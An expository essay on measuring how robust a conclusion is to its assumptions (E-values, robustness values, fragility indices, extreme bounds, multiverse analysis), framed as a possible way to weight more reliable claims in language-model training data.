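# Sensitivity of conclusions to their assumptions as a signal of training data reliability

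## What it means for a conclusion to depend on its assumptions

The sensitivity of a conclusion is the degree to which it changes when its assumptions change. Statisticians, economists and biologists have long used it to decide which results to rely on. Language models learn from text full of contradictory claims, and sensitivity might also help developers identify the more reliable claims and give them more weight.

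In each of two invented experiments, ten volunteers press a button when a light comes on, once in silence and once with a loud noise playing, and the experimenter notes how much slower each volunteer was with the noise. In experiment A the slowdowns are −10, −5, 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 50, 60 and 65 milliseconds. In experiment B they are 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30, 35, 10, 20 and 40 milliseconds. Both average 21 milliseconds, and both pass the usual test of statistical significance, meaning that an average this far from zero would turn up less than one time in twenty if noise made no difference.

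Now suppose the last three volunteers on each list had a response that took between 1,000 and 2,000 ms. Some psychologists throw out responses slower than 1,000 ms, because the person was probably not paying attention. Others set the limit at 2,000 ms, and published papers have also used 1,200, 1,500, 3,000 and 5,000 ms. The table shows the average slowdown under two of these limits, where p is the probability of an average at least that far from zero if noise made no difference.

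| | Limit of 2,000 ms (ten volunteers left) | Limit of 1,000 ms (seven left) |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment A | 21 ms, p = 0.04 | 5 ms, p = 0.27 |
| Experiment B | 21 ms, p < 0.001 | 20 ms, p = 0.003 |

"Noise slows people's responses" is a *claim*, a statement that can be true or false and usually the main conclusion of a study. The time limit is an *assumption*. The word covers anything a conclusion rests on that could reasonably have been otherwise, such as a data exclusion, the definition of a variable, a statistical model, or an unmeasured cause that the researcher takes to be absent. One complete set of analysis choices applied to a dataset is a *specification*, so the table holds two specifications for each experiment. A *robust* claim survives most defensible changes of assumption and a *fragile* claim survives few. As far as these two specifications go, the claim is robust on B's data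 and fragile on A's. (The sentence is the same in both cases. What differs is how firmly each dataset holds it up.)

Whether a conclusion is fragile or robust does not settle whether it is true. In A, noise may really slow people down, but mostly those who respond slowly anyway, in which case the stricter time limit removed the effect by excluding those volunteers. A's fragility shows only that its data are not enough to settle the matter. In B, if the experimenter always ran the silent trial first, tiredness could account for the whole slowdown, and no choice of time limit would reveal it. A claim is robust only to particular changes, and there may be others that nobody tried.

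### Reproducible, robust, replicable

Researchers use several words for the repeatability of results, often interchangeably. The Center for Open Science, a US non-profit, admits in *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) that it has done this too. Some of its "Reproducibility Projects" collected new data, which most people would call replication. It defined its terms more precisely for SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a large study of the credibility of social and behavioural science that it ran with support from DARPA, the US defence research agency.

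In SCORE's terms, *reproducibility* means getting the same result from the same data and the same analysis. Experiment A's result is reproducible, since anyone who applies the 2,000 ms limit to its ten numbers will get 21 ms. It is not *robust*, because that requires getting the same result from the same data under justifiable alternative analyses. *Replicability* means getting a consistent result for the same question from new data, which here would require new volunteers. A fragile result may still replicate if the effect was real and the first dataset was just too thin, and a robust result may not replicate if, for example, B's ten volunteers were unusual. SCORE found that the three measures were only modestly correlated with one another.

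Robustness is also separate from a claim's popularity and its source's reputation. If a thousand websites repeat that noise slows people by 21 ms, A's average still falls to 5 ms under the stricter limit. B's result would be no weaker if it appeared only in a single uncited thesis. It would then be a *minority finding*, a claim that few sources assert, whether or not it is robust. One well-regarded laboratory could have run both experiments and published them in the same issue of a journal, and B's result would still be more robust than A's. Popularity and reputation may well carry some information about robustness, but how much is an empirical question, and answering it requires a measure of robustness that includes neither.

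### Where the idea comes from

A published account of experiment A need not mention that the author tried a second time limit. In *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics*, Leamer (1983) similarly complained that researchers who analyze economic data fit many models, perhaps thousands, and report the one or the few they like. Leamer proposed reporting how the conclusion varies across a set of assumptions, because "an inference is not believable if it is fragile".

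Leamer's example was the effect of capital punishment on murder. A regression of 1950 murder rates in 44 US states on a full list of legal, economic and social variables suggests that each execution deters thirteen murders, with a standard error of seven. Leamer then imagined five researchers who disagree about which variables must stay in the equation and which are doubtful, and worked out the highest and lowest estimates each could reach by dropping or combining the doubtful ones. A "right winger", who insists on the punishment variables and doubts the rest, gets between 0.86 and 22.56 murders deterred per execution. A "bleeding heart", who traces murder to poverty and doubts the punishment variables, gets anything from 25.59 murders deterred to 12.37 murders *caused*. For three of the five, the range includes estimates that executions increase murder. Leamer concluded that any inference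 about deterrence from these data was too fragile to believe.

But for the other two researchers, the deterrent effect was not fragile at all. Whether a conclusion counts as fragile therefore depends on who decides which assumptions can change. McAleer and Pagan, in *What Will Take the Con Out of Econometrics?*, objected that this makes Leamer's method arbitrary in the same way as selective reporting. The objection seems right, at least as a warning, because any robustness score requires someone to list the defensible alternatives.

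Leamer also explained the limits of collecting more of the same evidence. Sampling uncertainty in an estimate shrinks as the data grow, but misspecification uncertainty, which comes from wrong assumptions, does not. Suppose a roomful of volunteers measures the width of a coin with rulers. Three more roomfuls would halve the standard error, but once the rulers are the main source of error, a micrometer would help more than additional volunteers. Evidence of a different kind reduces misspecification uncertainty, and averaging two studies with independent biases halves its variance. Repeating a claim on more websites is weaker than adding volunteers or using a different kind of evidence, because it adds no new measurements.

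Levins (1966) had proposed a similar idea for theoretical models in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*. Every workable model of a population contains false simplifications, so Levins suggested treating one problem with several models that simplify in different ways and trusting the results they share: "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". For example, three quite different models all led to the result that species in an uncertain environment evolve to use a broader range of conditions, which Levins called a robust theorem.

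Levins's fragile theorem is the more instructive one. It holds that a high natural growth rate leads to a smaller average population. The result follows from the standard logistic equation,

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{r x (K - x)}{K},$$

where $x$ is the size of the population, $r$ its growth rate and $K$ the number that the environment can carry. It also follows from a second model, with many predators and prey and no $K$. Two models agree, then. Yet in both of them a high $r$ also speeds the crash when a population has overshot, a property that nobody meant to build in and that may not hold in nature. Add a term $-px$ to the logistic equation for animals lost to outside predators, and the result can reverse: the population now settles at $K(1 - p/r)$, which *rises* with $r$.

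The philosopher William Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, turned this practice into a general method with four steps: examine several independent ways of deriving or measuring something, find what comes out the same, work out the conditions under which it does, and explain the cases where it does not. Some arithmetic shows why this should work. If each step of an argument has a 10% chance of error, a chain of ten steps has a $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, chance of holding up. Three independent one-step arguments for the same conclusion all fail with probability $0.1^3$, or one in a thousand.

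This reasoning works only if the routes are independent. When they share a hidden assumption, as Levins's two population models did, the result is what Wimsatt called illusory robustness. *The epistemic value of independent lies*, a later philosophical paper, goes further and concludes that arguments from probabilistic independence fail in most if not all cases where the routes are models. Re-analyses of a single dataset also lack independence. Every specification of experiment B uses the same ten people, so a claim that holds under a hundred specifications has not passed a hundred independent tests.

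### What a language model learns from contradictory text

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to what comes next in a text. In *pretraining*, the first and most expensive stage of its training, the model processes a very large collection of documents split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly so that the actual next token would have received a higher one. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, describes a collection of 5.93 trillion tokens from 3.87 billion documents, with web pages making up 76.1% of the tokens and academic PDFs 13.6%.

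Nobody checks 3.87 billion documents for consistency. A journal article reports 21 ms, a magazine repeats it, a re-analysis gets 5 ms, and all of them go in. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, takes this as the starting point: different documents give contradictory answers to the same question. The simplest thing a model could do about it is *frequency matching*. Suppose a fraction $q$ of the documents that address a question give a certain answer, and the model assigns that answer probability $s$. Its average penalty in training is

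$$-q \log s - (1 - q)\log(1 - s),$$

which is smallest when $s = q$. If nine documents in ten repeat the 21 ms and nothing else in the text helps to tell them apart, the best the model can do is give that figure 90%. The formula contains the share of documents and nothing about what happens to the claim under a different time limit. Trained models do not simply match frequencies, and often lean towards the correct answer, but the objective itself does not reward robustness.

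Developers select their text before training. The Olmo 3 team scored web pages with a classifier trained to distinguish question-and-answer and chat texts from ordinary web pages. The team also cited earlier work in which pages with more copies tended to be of higher quality, although it then removed the copies. The classifier's score measures how closely a page resembles the question-and-answer and chat texts, and the number of copies is closer to a measure of popularity. A well-written and widely copied article about experiment A would score well on both.

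### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is *calibrated* if their stated confidence matches how often they are right. For example, 70% of the claims they hold with 70% confidence should be true. The same definition applies to the probabilities a language model assigns to claims. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) gives an early example using 85 rain forecasts from the US Weather Bureau. When the forecasters put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained half the time. Rain was more frequent when they gave it a higher probability, but their forecasts were too confident.

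Brier's paper is better known for a score that meteorologists still use. In its usual form, the *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A lower score is better. Someone who says 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. (Brier summed over both outcomes, rain and no rain, which doubles all these figures.) If an event happens with frequency $q$, the best constant forecast is $q$, so exaggerating one's confidence makes the average score worse.

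Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful, as ten of Brier's forecasts show. It rained on three of the ten occasions. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding when to carry an umbrella, with a Brier score of 0.21. The real forecasts, which varied with the weather, scored a better 0.095. A language model could likewise become better calibrated by giving vague probabilities for everything, and the Brier score would reveal some of that where a calibration table would not.

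### The proposal

The idea is to train language models to favour robust claims over fragile ones, in the hope that their probabilities then fit the truth better. It has four steps.

1. Give each claim a robustness score. Where the data are available, re-run the analysis under other assumptions. Where they are not, estimate the score from the text.
2. Check that the score tracks truth, for instance by seeing whether high-scoring claims hold up more often in new data.
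3. Put the score into pretraining, by giving robust claims more weight or by labelling fragile ones.
4. Compare the resulting model with an ordinary one on calibration, and on what it has retained of minority findings.

The closest precedent for the first step is the Center for Open Science's *SCORE*, whose objectives included algorithms to attach confidence scores to research claims across large bodies of work. Those scores were meant to help researchers and institutions decide which claims to scrutinise, and training language models was not among the stated aims. Researchers have studied the other steps separately, but there seems to be no published experiment that joins all four. This gap matters because the proposal is a chain of the kind Wimsatt warned about. If each step had an independent 80% chance of working, the whole would work about 41% of the time.

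The main worry is that such training would lose true findings that few people support. A new discovery often has only one small study behind it, and changing a time limit can easily overturn a small study's result. If noise slows only the slow responders, a model trained to discount experiment A would have learned to discount a true finding. A subtler danger arises in the first step, where a program estimates robustness from text. The program may pick up whatever goes along with robustness in its examples, such as confident prose, a famous journal or many citations, and its score would then measure popularity.

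But minority findings could also gain weight. Under frequency matching, experiment B hardly counts because it appears in an uncited thesis, even if its result holds up under re-analysis. A score that measured only whether the result holds under changed assumptions would give it more weight. Whether the proposal helps or hurts unpopular but true findings therefore depends a good deal on how well the score distinguishes robustness from agreement.

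## Measuring how much change a single result can bear

Lowering the time limit from 2,000 ms to 1,000 ms undid experiment A's conclusion. That does not show how small a change would have been enough, or whether the conclusion was even more sensitive to some other assumption. Statisticians have several measures of how far one assumption can move before a conclusion fails. The measures cover different assumptions, so a result can be very robust on one and fragile on another, as experiment A is.

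### Unmeasured causes

In a Brazilian study, infants who drank only formula were 3.9 times as likely to die of a respiratory infection as infants who drank only breast milk. The investigators adjusted for age, birth weight, social status, the mother's education and family income, but not for smoking. Mothers who smoke may breastfeed less, and their smoke may harm the child's lungs, so smoking could account for part of the higher risk even if formula were harmless. Epidemiologists call such a factor a *confounder*.

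VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, used this study to introduce the *E-value*. They describe a hidden confounder by two risk ratios. $RR_{EU}$ is how many times more common it is in one group than in the other. If 40% of formula-feeding mothers smoke and 20% of breastfeeding mothers do, $RR_{EU}$ is 2. $RR_{UD}$ is how many times the confounder multiplies the risk of death. Such a confounder can inflate the observed risk ratio by at most a factor of

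$$B = \frac{RR_{UD} \times RR_{EU}}{RR_{UD} + RR_{EU} - 1}.$$

If smoking quadruples the risk and is twice as common among formula-feeding mothers, $B$ is 8/5, or 1.6. The true risk ratio could then be as low as 3.9/1.6, or about 2.4, so smoking could not explain the whole result.

A critic could complain that the 4 and the 2 are guesses. To get the E-value, the analyst sets the two ratios equal and solves for the value that would explain everything. If both are $E$, the confounder cancels an observed ratio $RR$ when $E^2/(2E-1) = RR$, which gives

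$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR - 1)}.$$

A risk ratio of 2 gives an E-value of 3.41. The formula study's risk ratio of 3.9 gives 7.26, and the lower end of its 95% confidence interval, 1.8, gives 3.0. If one of a confounder's two ratios is below 7.26, the other must be above 7.26 for the confounder to explain away the estimate of 3.9. For a protective effect, with a risk ratio below 1, the analyst inverts the ratio before calculating the E-value.

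The E-value and the p-value can rank results differently. VanderWeele and Ding compare two other findings about breastfeeding. One links it to less childhood leukaemia (risk ratio 0.80, p < 0.001) and the other to less ovarian cancer in the mother (odds ratio 0.5, p = 0.006). The leukaemia finding has the smaller p-value, but its E-value is 1.8, against 3.4 for ovarian cancer. A large sample can give a small effect a very low p-value, but it doesn't rule out that a modest confounder explains the effect.

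However, the E-value is calculated from the risk ratio alone, so ranking studies by E-value is the same as ranking them by effect size. Whether 3.4 is high depends on which confounders are still plausible after the adjustments, and the ovarian cancer study had not adjusted for socioeconomic status. Researchers also interpret similar E-values in opposite ways. VanderWeele and Ding calculated an E-value of 1.71 for a link between early weaning and being overweight at 20, and concluded that fairly modest confounding could explain it. *Association between the serum uric acid-to-creatinine ratio index and the risk of preeclampsia*, a study of older pregnant women, reports an E-value of 1.73 and calls its finding "moderately robust". *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* recommends that researchers name specific confounders and compare the E-value with the known associations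 for them. The E-value also cannot detect measurement error, biased selection of participants or selective reporting.

Social scientists more often report regression coefficients than risk ratios. For these, Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, proposed the *robustness value*. The recorded variables in a regression leave some of the variation in the treatment and some of the variation in the outcome unexplained. The robustness value is the share of both leftovers that a confounder would have to explain to bring the estimated effect to zero. It needs two numbers: $t$, which is the estimate divided by its standard error, and the degrees of freedom, $df$, which is the number of observations minus the number of coefficients. With $f = |t|/\sqrt{df}$, a confounder that explains a share $RV$ of each leftover cancels the estimate exactly when $RV/\sqrt{1-RV} = f$, so

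$$RV = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{f^4 + 4f^2} - f^2\right).$$

A $t$ of 4 with 400 degrees of freedom gives $f = 0.2$ and a robustness value of about 18%. The same $t$ with 40,000 degrees of freedom gives a robustness value of 2%. The two results have almost the same p-value, but the second effect is much smaller. It was detectable because the sample was large, and a weak confounder could produce it.

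The formula can make small studies look more robust than they are. Experiment A has a $t$ of 2.42 and 9 degrees of freedom, which gives a robustness value of 54%. The value is high because the average slowdown is large relative to the scatter, even though ten volunteers are too few to estimate it precisely. Cinelli and Hazlett also have a stricter version, based on when the result stops being statistically significant. A scores zero on this version because adding any extra variable, even a useless one, removes a degree of freedom, and that loss alone makes the result non-significant.

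In *sensemakr*, a guide to software for these calculations, Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett analyse a survey of 1,276 refugees from Darfur. People injured in attacks on their villages held more favourable attitudes to peace, by 0.097 on an index from 0 to 1. With $t = 4.18$ and 783 degrees of freedom, the robustness value is 13.9%, or 7.6% for keeping significance. To judge whether these values are large, they compare hypothetical confounders with variables in the survey. Gender mattered a good deal, because the attackers targeted women for sexual violence. A confounder as strong as gender would explain at most 12.5% of the leftover variation in attitudes and 0.9% of that in injury, so it would not eliminate the effect. But a confounder only a fifth as strong as the person's home village would turn the estimate negative, to −0.068. Cinelli and colleagues think such a confounder is unlikely,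 since villages already capture most of what determined both violence and attitudes. Their argument is reasonable, but it depends on knowledge of the attacks that the formula doesn't include. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) notes that using such metrics usually requires direct judgements about how large the biases could plausibly be.

Researchers were slow to adopt formal sensitivity analysis. Cinelli and Hazlett found 64 non-experimental papers with a clear causal strategy in three leading political science journals in 2017, and only four used it. The robustness value has since spread more widely than many earlier methods, according to *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026).

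One of those earlier methods is *Rosenbaum bounds*, which the statistician Paul Rosenbaum developed for studies that pair each treated person with a similar untreated one. Without a hidden factor, each member of a pair was equally likely to be treated. Rosenbaum supposed that a hidden factor could multiply those odds by up to $\Gamma$, and looked for the smallest $\Gamma$ at which the result might lose significance. Suppose the two people fare differently in 20 pairs, and the treated person does better in 16 of them. If the treatment has no effect and $\Gamma = 1$, the chance of at least 16 is 0.006. With $\Gamma = 1.5$, the hidden factor can raise the probability in each pair from 0.5 to $\Gamma/(1+\Gamma) = 0.6$. The chance is then 0.051, so the result loses significance at the 0.05 level when $\Gamma$ is about 1.5. This is a strict test, because it lets the hidden factor predict the outcome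 almost perfectly. The E-value and the robustness value treat the strength of the link between the hidden factor and the outcome as a second quantity, which can be small.

### Dropped or altered observations

None of the measures so far would reveal that experiment A's result depends on a single volunteer. Without the volunteer who slowed by 65 ms, the average slowdown falls from 21 to 16 ms and p rises from 0.04 to 0.08. In experiment B every volunteer slowed down, so removing volunteers cannot reverse the sign of the average.

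Medical researchers have a measure of this kind for trials with a yes-or-no outcome. *Fragility measures for typical cases* traces it to Feinstein, who calculated how far an estimate moves when two patients' outcomes change. Walsh and colleagues (2014) turned this into the *fragility index*, the number of patients whose outcomes must change before the result stops being significant. *The Fragility of Statistically Significant Results in Randomized Clinical Trials for COVID-19* uses a typical procedure, which changes one non-event to an event in the group with fewer events, recalculates p with Fisher's exact test (a test for small tables of counts), and repeats these steps until p reaches 0.05.

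Suppose 8 of 100 patients die on a new drug and 20 of 100 die on a placebo, giving p = 0.024. A ninth death on the drug would raise p to 0.043, and a tenth would raise it to 0.073. The fragility index is 2 because two more deaths on the drug would bring p above 0.05. In *The Fragility Index in a Cohort of Pediatric Randomized Controlled Trials*, Matics, Khan and colleagues (2017) found a median index of 7 among 17 significant trials in children, and the middle half of the trials ranged from 2 to 11.

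The fragility index largely restates the p-value and the size of the trial, so these small numbers are less alarming than they sound. A trial ten times as large, with 160 deaths among 1,000 patients on the drug and 200 among 1,000 on the placebo, would have almost the same p-value, 0.023, and a benefit only a third as large. Yet its fragility index would be 6, three times that of the small trial, because each patient has less effect on the result. Any trial whose p-value is just under 0.05 will also have a low index, because changing a few outcomes is enough to push it over the threshold. Oeding, Ayeni and colleagues (2024), in *Are orthopaedic randomized controlled trials as statistically fragile as portrayed?*, called for better interpretation of the index for trials in their own field. The index also ignores timing. The COVID-19 analysis counted deaths and other events during follow-up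 but ignored when patients had left the study, which matters if the drug mainly delays death.

Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, look for the small set of observations whose removal changes a conclusion most. Their method works for most common statistical models, not just those for yes-or-no outcomes. Trying every set would take too long. Even testing every set of four from 400 observations would take over 33 years at one second per analysis. Instead, they give each observation a weight of 1 and calculate how fast the result changes as that weight falls. For a simple average, the rate is the observation's distance from the average divided by the number of observations. For A's slowest volunteer it is (65 − 21)/10 = 4.4, so the predicted average without that person is 16.6. The true average is 16.1. The analyst then sorts the observations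 by these rates, adds up the largest until the predicted change is big enough to alter the conclusion, and reruns the analysis without those observations to confirm the change.

Broderick and colleagues applied this to seven randomised trials of microcredit (small loans to poor households). In the largest, which covered 16,561 households in Mexico, access to loans lowered business profits by an estimated 4.55 dollars a fortnight, adjusted for purchasing power, with a standard error of 5.88. Removing one household changes the estimate to a gain of 0.40 dollars. Removing fifteen changes it to a statistically significant gain of 7.03 dollars, with a standard error of 2.55.

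An estimate of −4.55 with a standard error of 5.88 was never good evidence that profits fell, so the one-household reversal is less dramatic than it sounds. The fifteen-household result matters more, because a reader might well have concluded that the loans made no difference. Another of their examples began with strong results. In Oregon, a lottery decided which low-income adults could join Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme. Joining raised the share of people who said their health was not poor by 9.9 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.8. Removing 155 people, or 0.66% of the sample, reverses the sign, and removing 219 makes the reversed effect significant.

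The mathematics explains how such a precise estimate can depend on so few people. Removing a fraction $\alpha$ of the observations can reverse the sign, to a good approximation for small $\alpha$, only if

$$\frac{|t|}{\sqrt{N}} \le T_\alpha,$$

where $N$ is the number of observations and $T_\alpha$ depends on how the influence is spread among them. For $\alpha$ = 1%, $T_\alpha$ is 0.027 if the influences follow a bell curve, and it can never exceed 0.0995. Statistical significance needs only a $t$ of about 2, however large $N$ is. So as a sample grows, a tiny effect eventually becomes significant, but it never becomes robust to losing 1% of the data. This can happen even when the model is correct and the data contain no odd values.

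Trimming extreme values doesn't necessarily help either. In a study of Mexican cash transfers, the researchers removed the largest consumption figures, which belonged to households too well-off to qualify. The estimated benefit to ineligible households still lost statistical significance when Broderick and colleagues dropped three observations. They had to drop 697 observations, or 6.6% of the sample, to reverse the final period's result for the poor households that received the money.

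The fragility of the Mexican estimate matters even though nobody would lose exactly the fifteen most influential households by accident, and a random gap in the survey would hardly move the estimate. Gaps are often not random, and the next population that receives loans will have a different mix of households. Broderick and colleagues advise researchers to keep a fragile result but be more cautious about applying it to other populations. Their method cannot detect an error that affects every observation alike, as tiredness might have done in experiment B.

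### Which assumption matters most

When an analysis rests on several assumptions, it helps to know which of them is responsible for most of the variation in its results. Engineers often use *Sobol indices* for this, after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. The analyst lets all the assumptions vary, records the result $Y$ each time, and calculates for each assumption $X$

$$S = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(E[Y \mid X])}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}.$$

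The numerator measures how much the average result differs between settings of $X$, so $S$ is the share of the total variance that comes from $X$ alone.

In Experiment A, for example, the time limit can be 2,000 or 1,000 ms, and the slowdowns can be summarized by their mean or median.

| | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of 2,000 ms | 21 ms | 12.5 ms |
| Limit of 1,000 ms | 5 ms | 5 ms |

The four results have a variance of 43.5. Averaging across each row gives 16.75 and 5, and their variance is 34.5, so the time limit has an index of 0.79. Averaging down each column gives 13 and 8.75, so the choice of summary has an index of 0.10. The remaining 0.10 is an interaction, because the summary matters only under the looser limit. The time limit accounts for most of the variance, so it is the assumption to debate first.

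The indices show where the variation comes from but not whether there is enough of it to change the conclusion. If every result in the table were 1,000 ms higher, the indices would be identical and the conclusion would be safe. The indices also depend on which options the analyst lists and how likely each is, so adding a third time limit would change them all. Broderick and colleagues suggest Sobol's approach as a complement to their own, because theirs covers only small changes to the original analysis.

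### Worst cases, and why nearly everything fails them

Leamer's five imaginary researchers each reached a highest and a lowest estimate of deterrence. The formal version is *extreme bounds analysis*, and its best-known application is to economic growth. By the 1990s economists had found around 60 variables that were significant in at least one regression explaining why some countries grow faster than others. Theory gave little guidance about which belonged in the equation. Levine and Renelt (1992) tested such variables by running each one alongside a fixed set of standard variables and every combination of up to three others. If regression $j$ gives an estimate $\beta_j$ with standard error $\sigma_j$, the extreme bounds are

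$$\min_j(\beta_j - 2\sigma_j) \quad \text{and} \quad \max_j(\beta_j + 2\sigma_j).$$

A variable fails if its lower bound is negative and its upper bound is positive. Levine and Renelt concluded that few or no variables were robust, and some readers decided that they could learn nothing from the whole literature.

Sala-i-Martin (1997), in *I Just Ran Four Million Regressions*, responded that the extreme bounds test was at fault. One bad regression is enough to fail a variable, and each extra regression can only widen the bounds, so a variable is almost certain to fail if enough are run. Sala-i-Martin ran 30,856 regressions for each of 59 variables, and 58 of the variables failed. Some of those were significant in over 90% of their regressions and others in fewer than 1%, but all received the same label. The one variable to pass was the share of the population that follows Confucianism, which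 mostly identifies the fast-growing economies of East Asia. Sala-i-Martin wrote that in such a case "one is tempted to reject the test".

The alternative was to measure how much of the whole distribution of estimates lies on one side of zero, giving more weight to regressions that fit the data better. By that measure, 21 of the 59 variables passed a 95% threshold, including the rule of law, the number of coups and distance from the equator. Steel and Ley (1999), in *We Just Averaged over Two Trillion Cross-Country Growth Regressions*, weighted models by their probability given the data and broadly supported the more optimistic conclusion. Their averaged model also predicted held-out data better than any single model.

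Sala-i-Martin seems right that a worst-case test is a poor basis for a score, since a claim that fails once in 30,000 regressions gets the same result as one that fails nearly always. Such a test would also penalise claims that people have examined more thoroughly. But the replacement, as Sala-i-Martin acknowledged, can give extra weight to a regression that fits well for a bad reason, for instance because growth caused one of the variables that supposedly explain it. All 30,856 regressions also describe the same countries, so the 95% is not the probability that a variable really affects growth. Multiverse analysis is also based on counting how often a claim survives instead of checking whether it always does.

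### What a reader can calculate without the data

A robustness score for millions of claims would have to rely mostly on published text, because the data behind many results are hard to obtain. The measures differ a good deal in how well they can be estimated from text alone.

| Measure | What the analyst needs | Is a printed paper enough? |
|---|---|---|
| E-value | Risk ratio and its confidence interval | Yes |
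| Robustness value | $t$ and degrees of freedom | Yes, from a standard regression table |
| Fragility index | Events and patients in each group | Yes, for yes-or-no outcomes |
| Rosenbaum bounds | Outcomes within matched pairs | Only if the paper prints the pair counts |
| Dropping observations | The influence of every observation | No, though $t$ and $N$ give a limit |
| Sobol indices | Results under many combinations of assumptions | No |
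| Extreme bounds | Results with many sets of control variables | No |

The limit in the fifth row comes from the cap of 0.0995 on $T_\alpha$. With 10,000 observations, a result with a $t$ above 10 should keep its sign whichever 1% of the data is removed. A result with a $t$ of 5 might or might not, and finding out requires checking the data.

The three measures that need only a paper's printed results are easy to compute, but they use only the size of an effect, its precision and the number of people in the study. Two regressions with the same $t$ and degrees of freedom therefore get the same robustness value, even if one research team measured every plausible confounder and the other measured none. Comparing a hypothetical confounder with a measured variable, as in the Darfur study, also takes more than a standard regression table, which shows how strongly gender predicts attitudes but not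 how strongly it predicts who was injured. No formula applied to experiment A's printed result, 21 ms with p = 0.04, would reveal that three slow responses produced most of the effect.

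## Re-running a study under every defensible choice

An analyst who has experiment A's raw data can re-run the analysis under every reasonable combination of choices and count how often noise still seems to slow people down. This is called a *multiverse analysis*. Steegen and colleagues introduced the name in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (2016), where they pointed out that researchers partly construct their data when they exclude some people, sort others into categories and combine answers into scores. Most of these steps have several reasonable options, so one set of raw data can lead to many datasets, each with its own result. A published paper usually reports only one of these results.

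### A small example

The analyst starts by listing the choices. Three choices in the noise experiments are the time limit, the statistical test, and whether to count the first volunteer, who took part while the experimenter was still adjusting the equipment.

The analysis involves three choices. The time limit can be 2,000, 1,500 or 1,000 ms. Suppose that only the last volunteer on each list took longer than 1,500 ms. The first volunteer can be kept or excluded. The test can be the usual t-test, which uses the average slowdown, or a rank test (the Wilcoxon signed-rank test), which uses only the order of the slowdowns by size, so one huge value matters less. These choices give 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations.

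Some combinations make no sense even though each option is fine on its own, so *Multicurious* (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026), a guide to the method, advises checking whole combinations as well as single options. Under the 1,000 ms limit and without the first volunteer, experiment A has six people left, one of whom had a slowdown of exactly zero. The rank test ignores zeros, and with five people its p-value cannot fall below 0.06, whatever their slowdowns. The analyst discards this combination for experiment A, and also for experiment B so that both are analyzed under the same eleven specifications.

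The analyst then runs all eleven. These are the p-values for experiment A:

| Time limit | Everyone, t-test | Everyone, rank test | Without the first volunteer, t-test | Without the first volunteer, rank test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 ms | 0.039 | 0.043 | 0.025 | 0.023 |
| 1,500 ms | 0.080 | 0.086 | 0.053 | 0.047 |
| 1,000 ms | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.11 | discarded |

The last step is to summarise the results as the *share supported*, the fraction of defensible specifications in which a claim keeps its sign and statistical significance. The average slowdown is positive in all eleven specifications, but p is below 0.05 in only five, so the share supported is 5/11, or 45%. For experiment B it is 11/11, or 100%.

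The time limit again matters most in the table. All four results are significant under the loosest limit, one under the middle limit and none under the strictest. The middle row also shows a weakness of counting significant results. Without the first volunteer, the two tests give p-values of 0.053 and 0.047 on the same eight people, but only the second counts as significant. Steegen and colleagues suggested averaging the p-values instead, which gives 0.10 for A and 0.004 for B. They interpret the average as the p-value of a study that picked its specification at random.

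Like Sala-i-Martin's 95%, this 45% is not the probability that the claim is true, and the eleven specifications may not be equally likely to be right. Short and colleagues warn that a result is not more likely to be correct just because it appears more often in the grid. A robustness score based on the share of specifications that support the claim also reduces the strength of the evidence to a single number, which Steegen and colleagues did not intend their method to do.

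### Two real grids

Steegen and colleagues tried their method on a 2013 paper by Durante, Rae and Griskevicius. It had reported that single women were less religious at the fertile point of their cycle, while women in relationships were more religious, with p = 0.012 in the first study and 0.004 in the second. Steegen and colleagues listed five choices: which days count as fertile, how to estimate the next period, who counts as single, and two rules for excluding women with irregular cycles or uncertain dates. They took most of the alternatives from other papers by Durante and collaborators, who would therefore have had little reason to call them unreasonable.

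For the first study, this gave 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations. Sixty were inconsistent, for example because they used a woman's own report of her cycle length to exclude her but a length calculated from her period dates to predict her next period. Of the remaining 120, only seven gave a significant result. In the second study, 88 of 210 did, or 42%.

Much of the disagreement came from one badly worded answer on the questionnaire, "dating or involved with only one partner", which could describe a single woman or one in a relationship. In the second study, the result for attitudes to social issues was nearly always significant when the analysts counted women who gave this answer as single, and never when they counted them as in a relationship. A clearer question would have cut the grid from 210 specifications to 70. Registering the analysis in advance would not have helped, because it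 would have fixed one specification and left the other 209 unexamined.

A grid can also strengthen confidence in a finding. Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, re-analysed a study that found that news outlets cover China more if their country trades more with it. They varied six choices, including the search words, the minimum number of articles per outlet and the statistical model, and ran 144 combinations. Every estimate was positive, and most of the 95% intervals excluded zero. Because some did not, the share of combinations counted as supporting the claim is below 100%, even though the direction of the effect never changed.

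### Specification curves

Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020) developed a closely related method, *specification curve analysis*. The analyst plots all the estimates in order of size and marks under each one the options that produced it. If nearly all the estimates at one end share an option, that option is probably why they are so high or low. Simonsohn and colleagues applied the method to a well-known claim that hurricanes with feminine names cause more harm than those with masculine names, and found that the claim was not robust.

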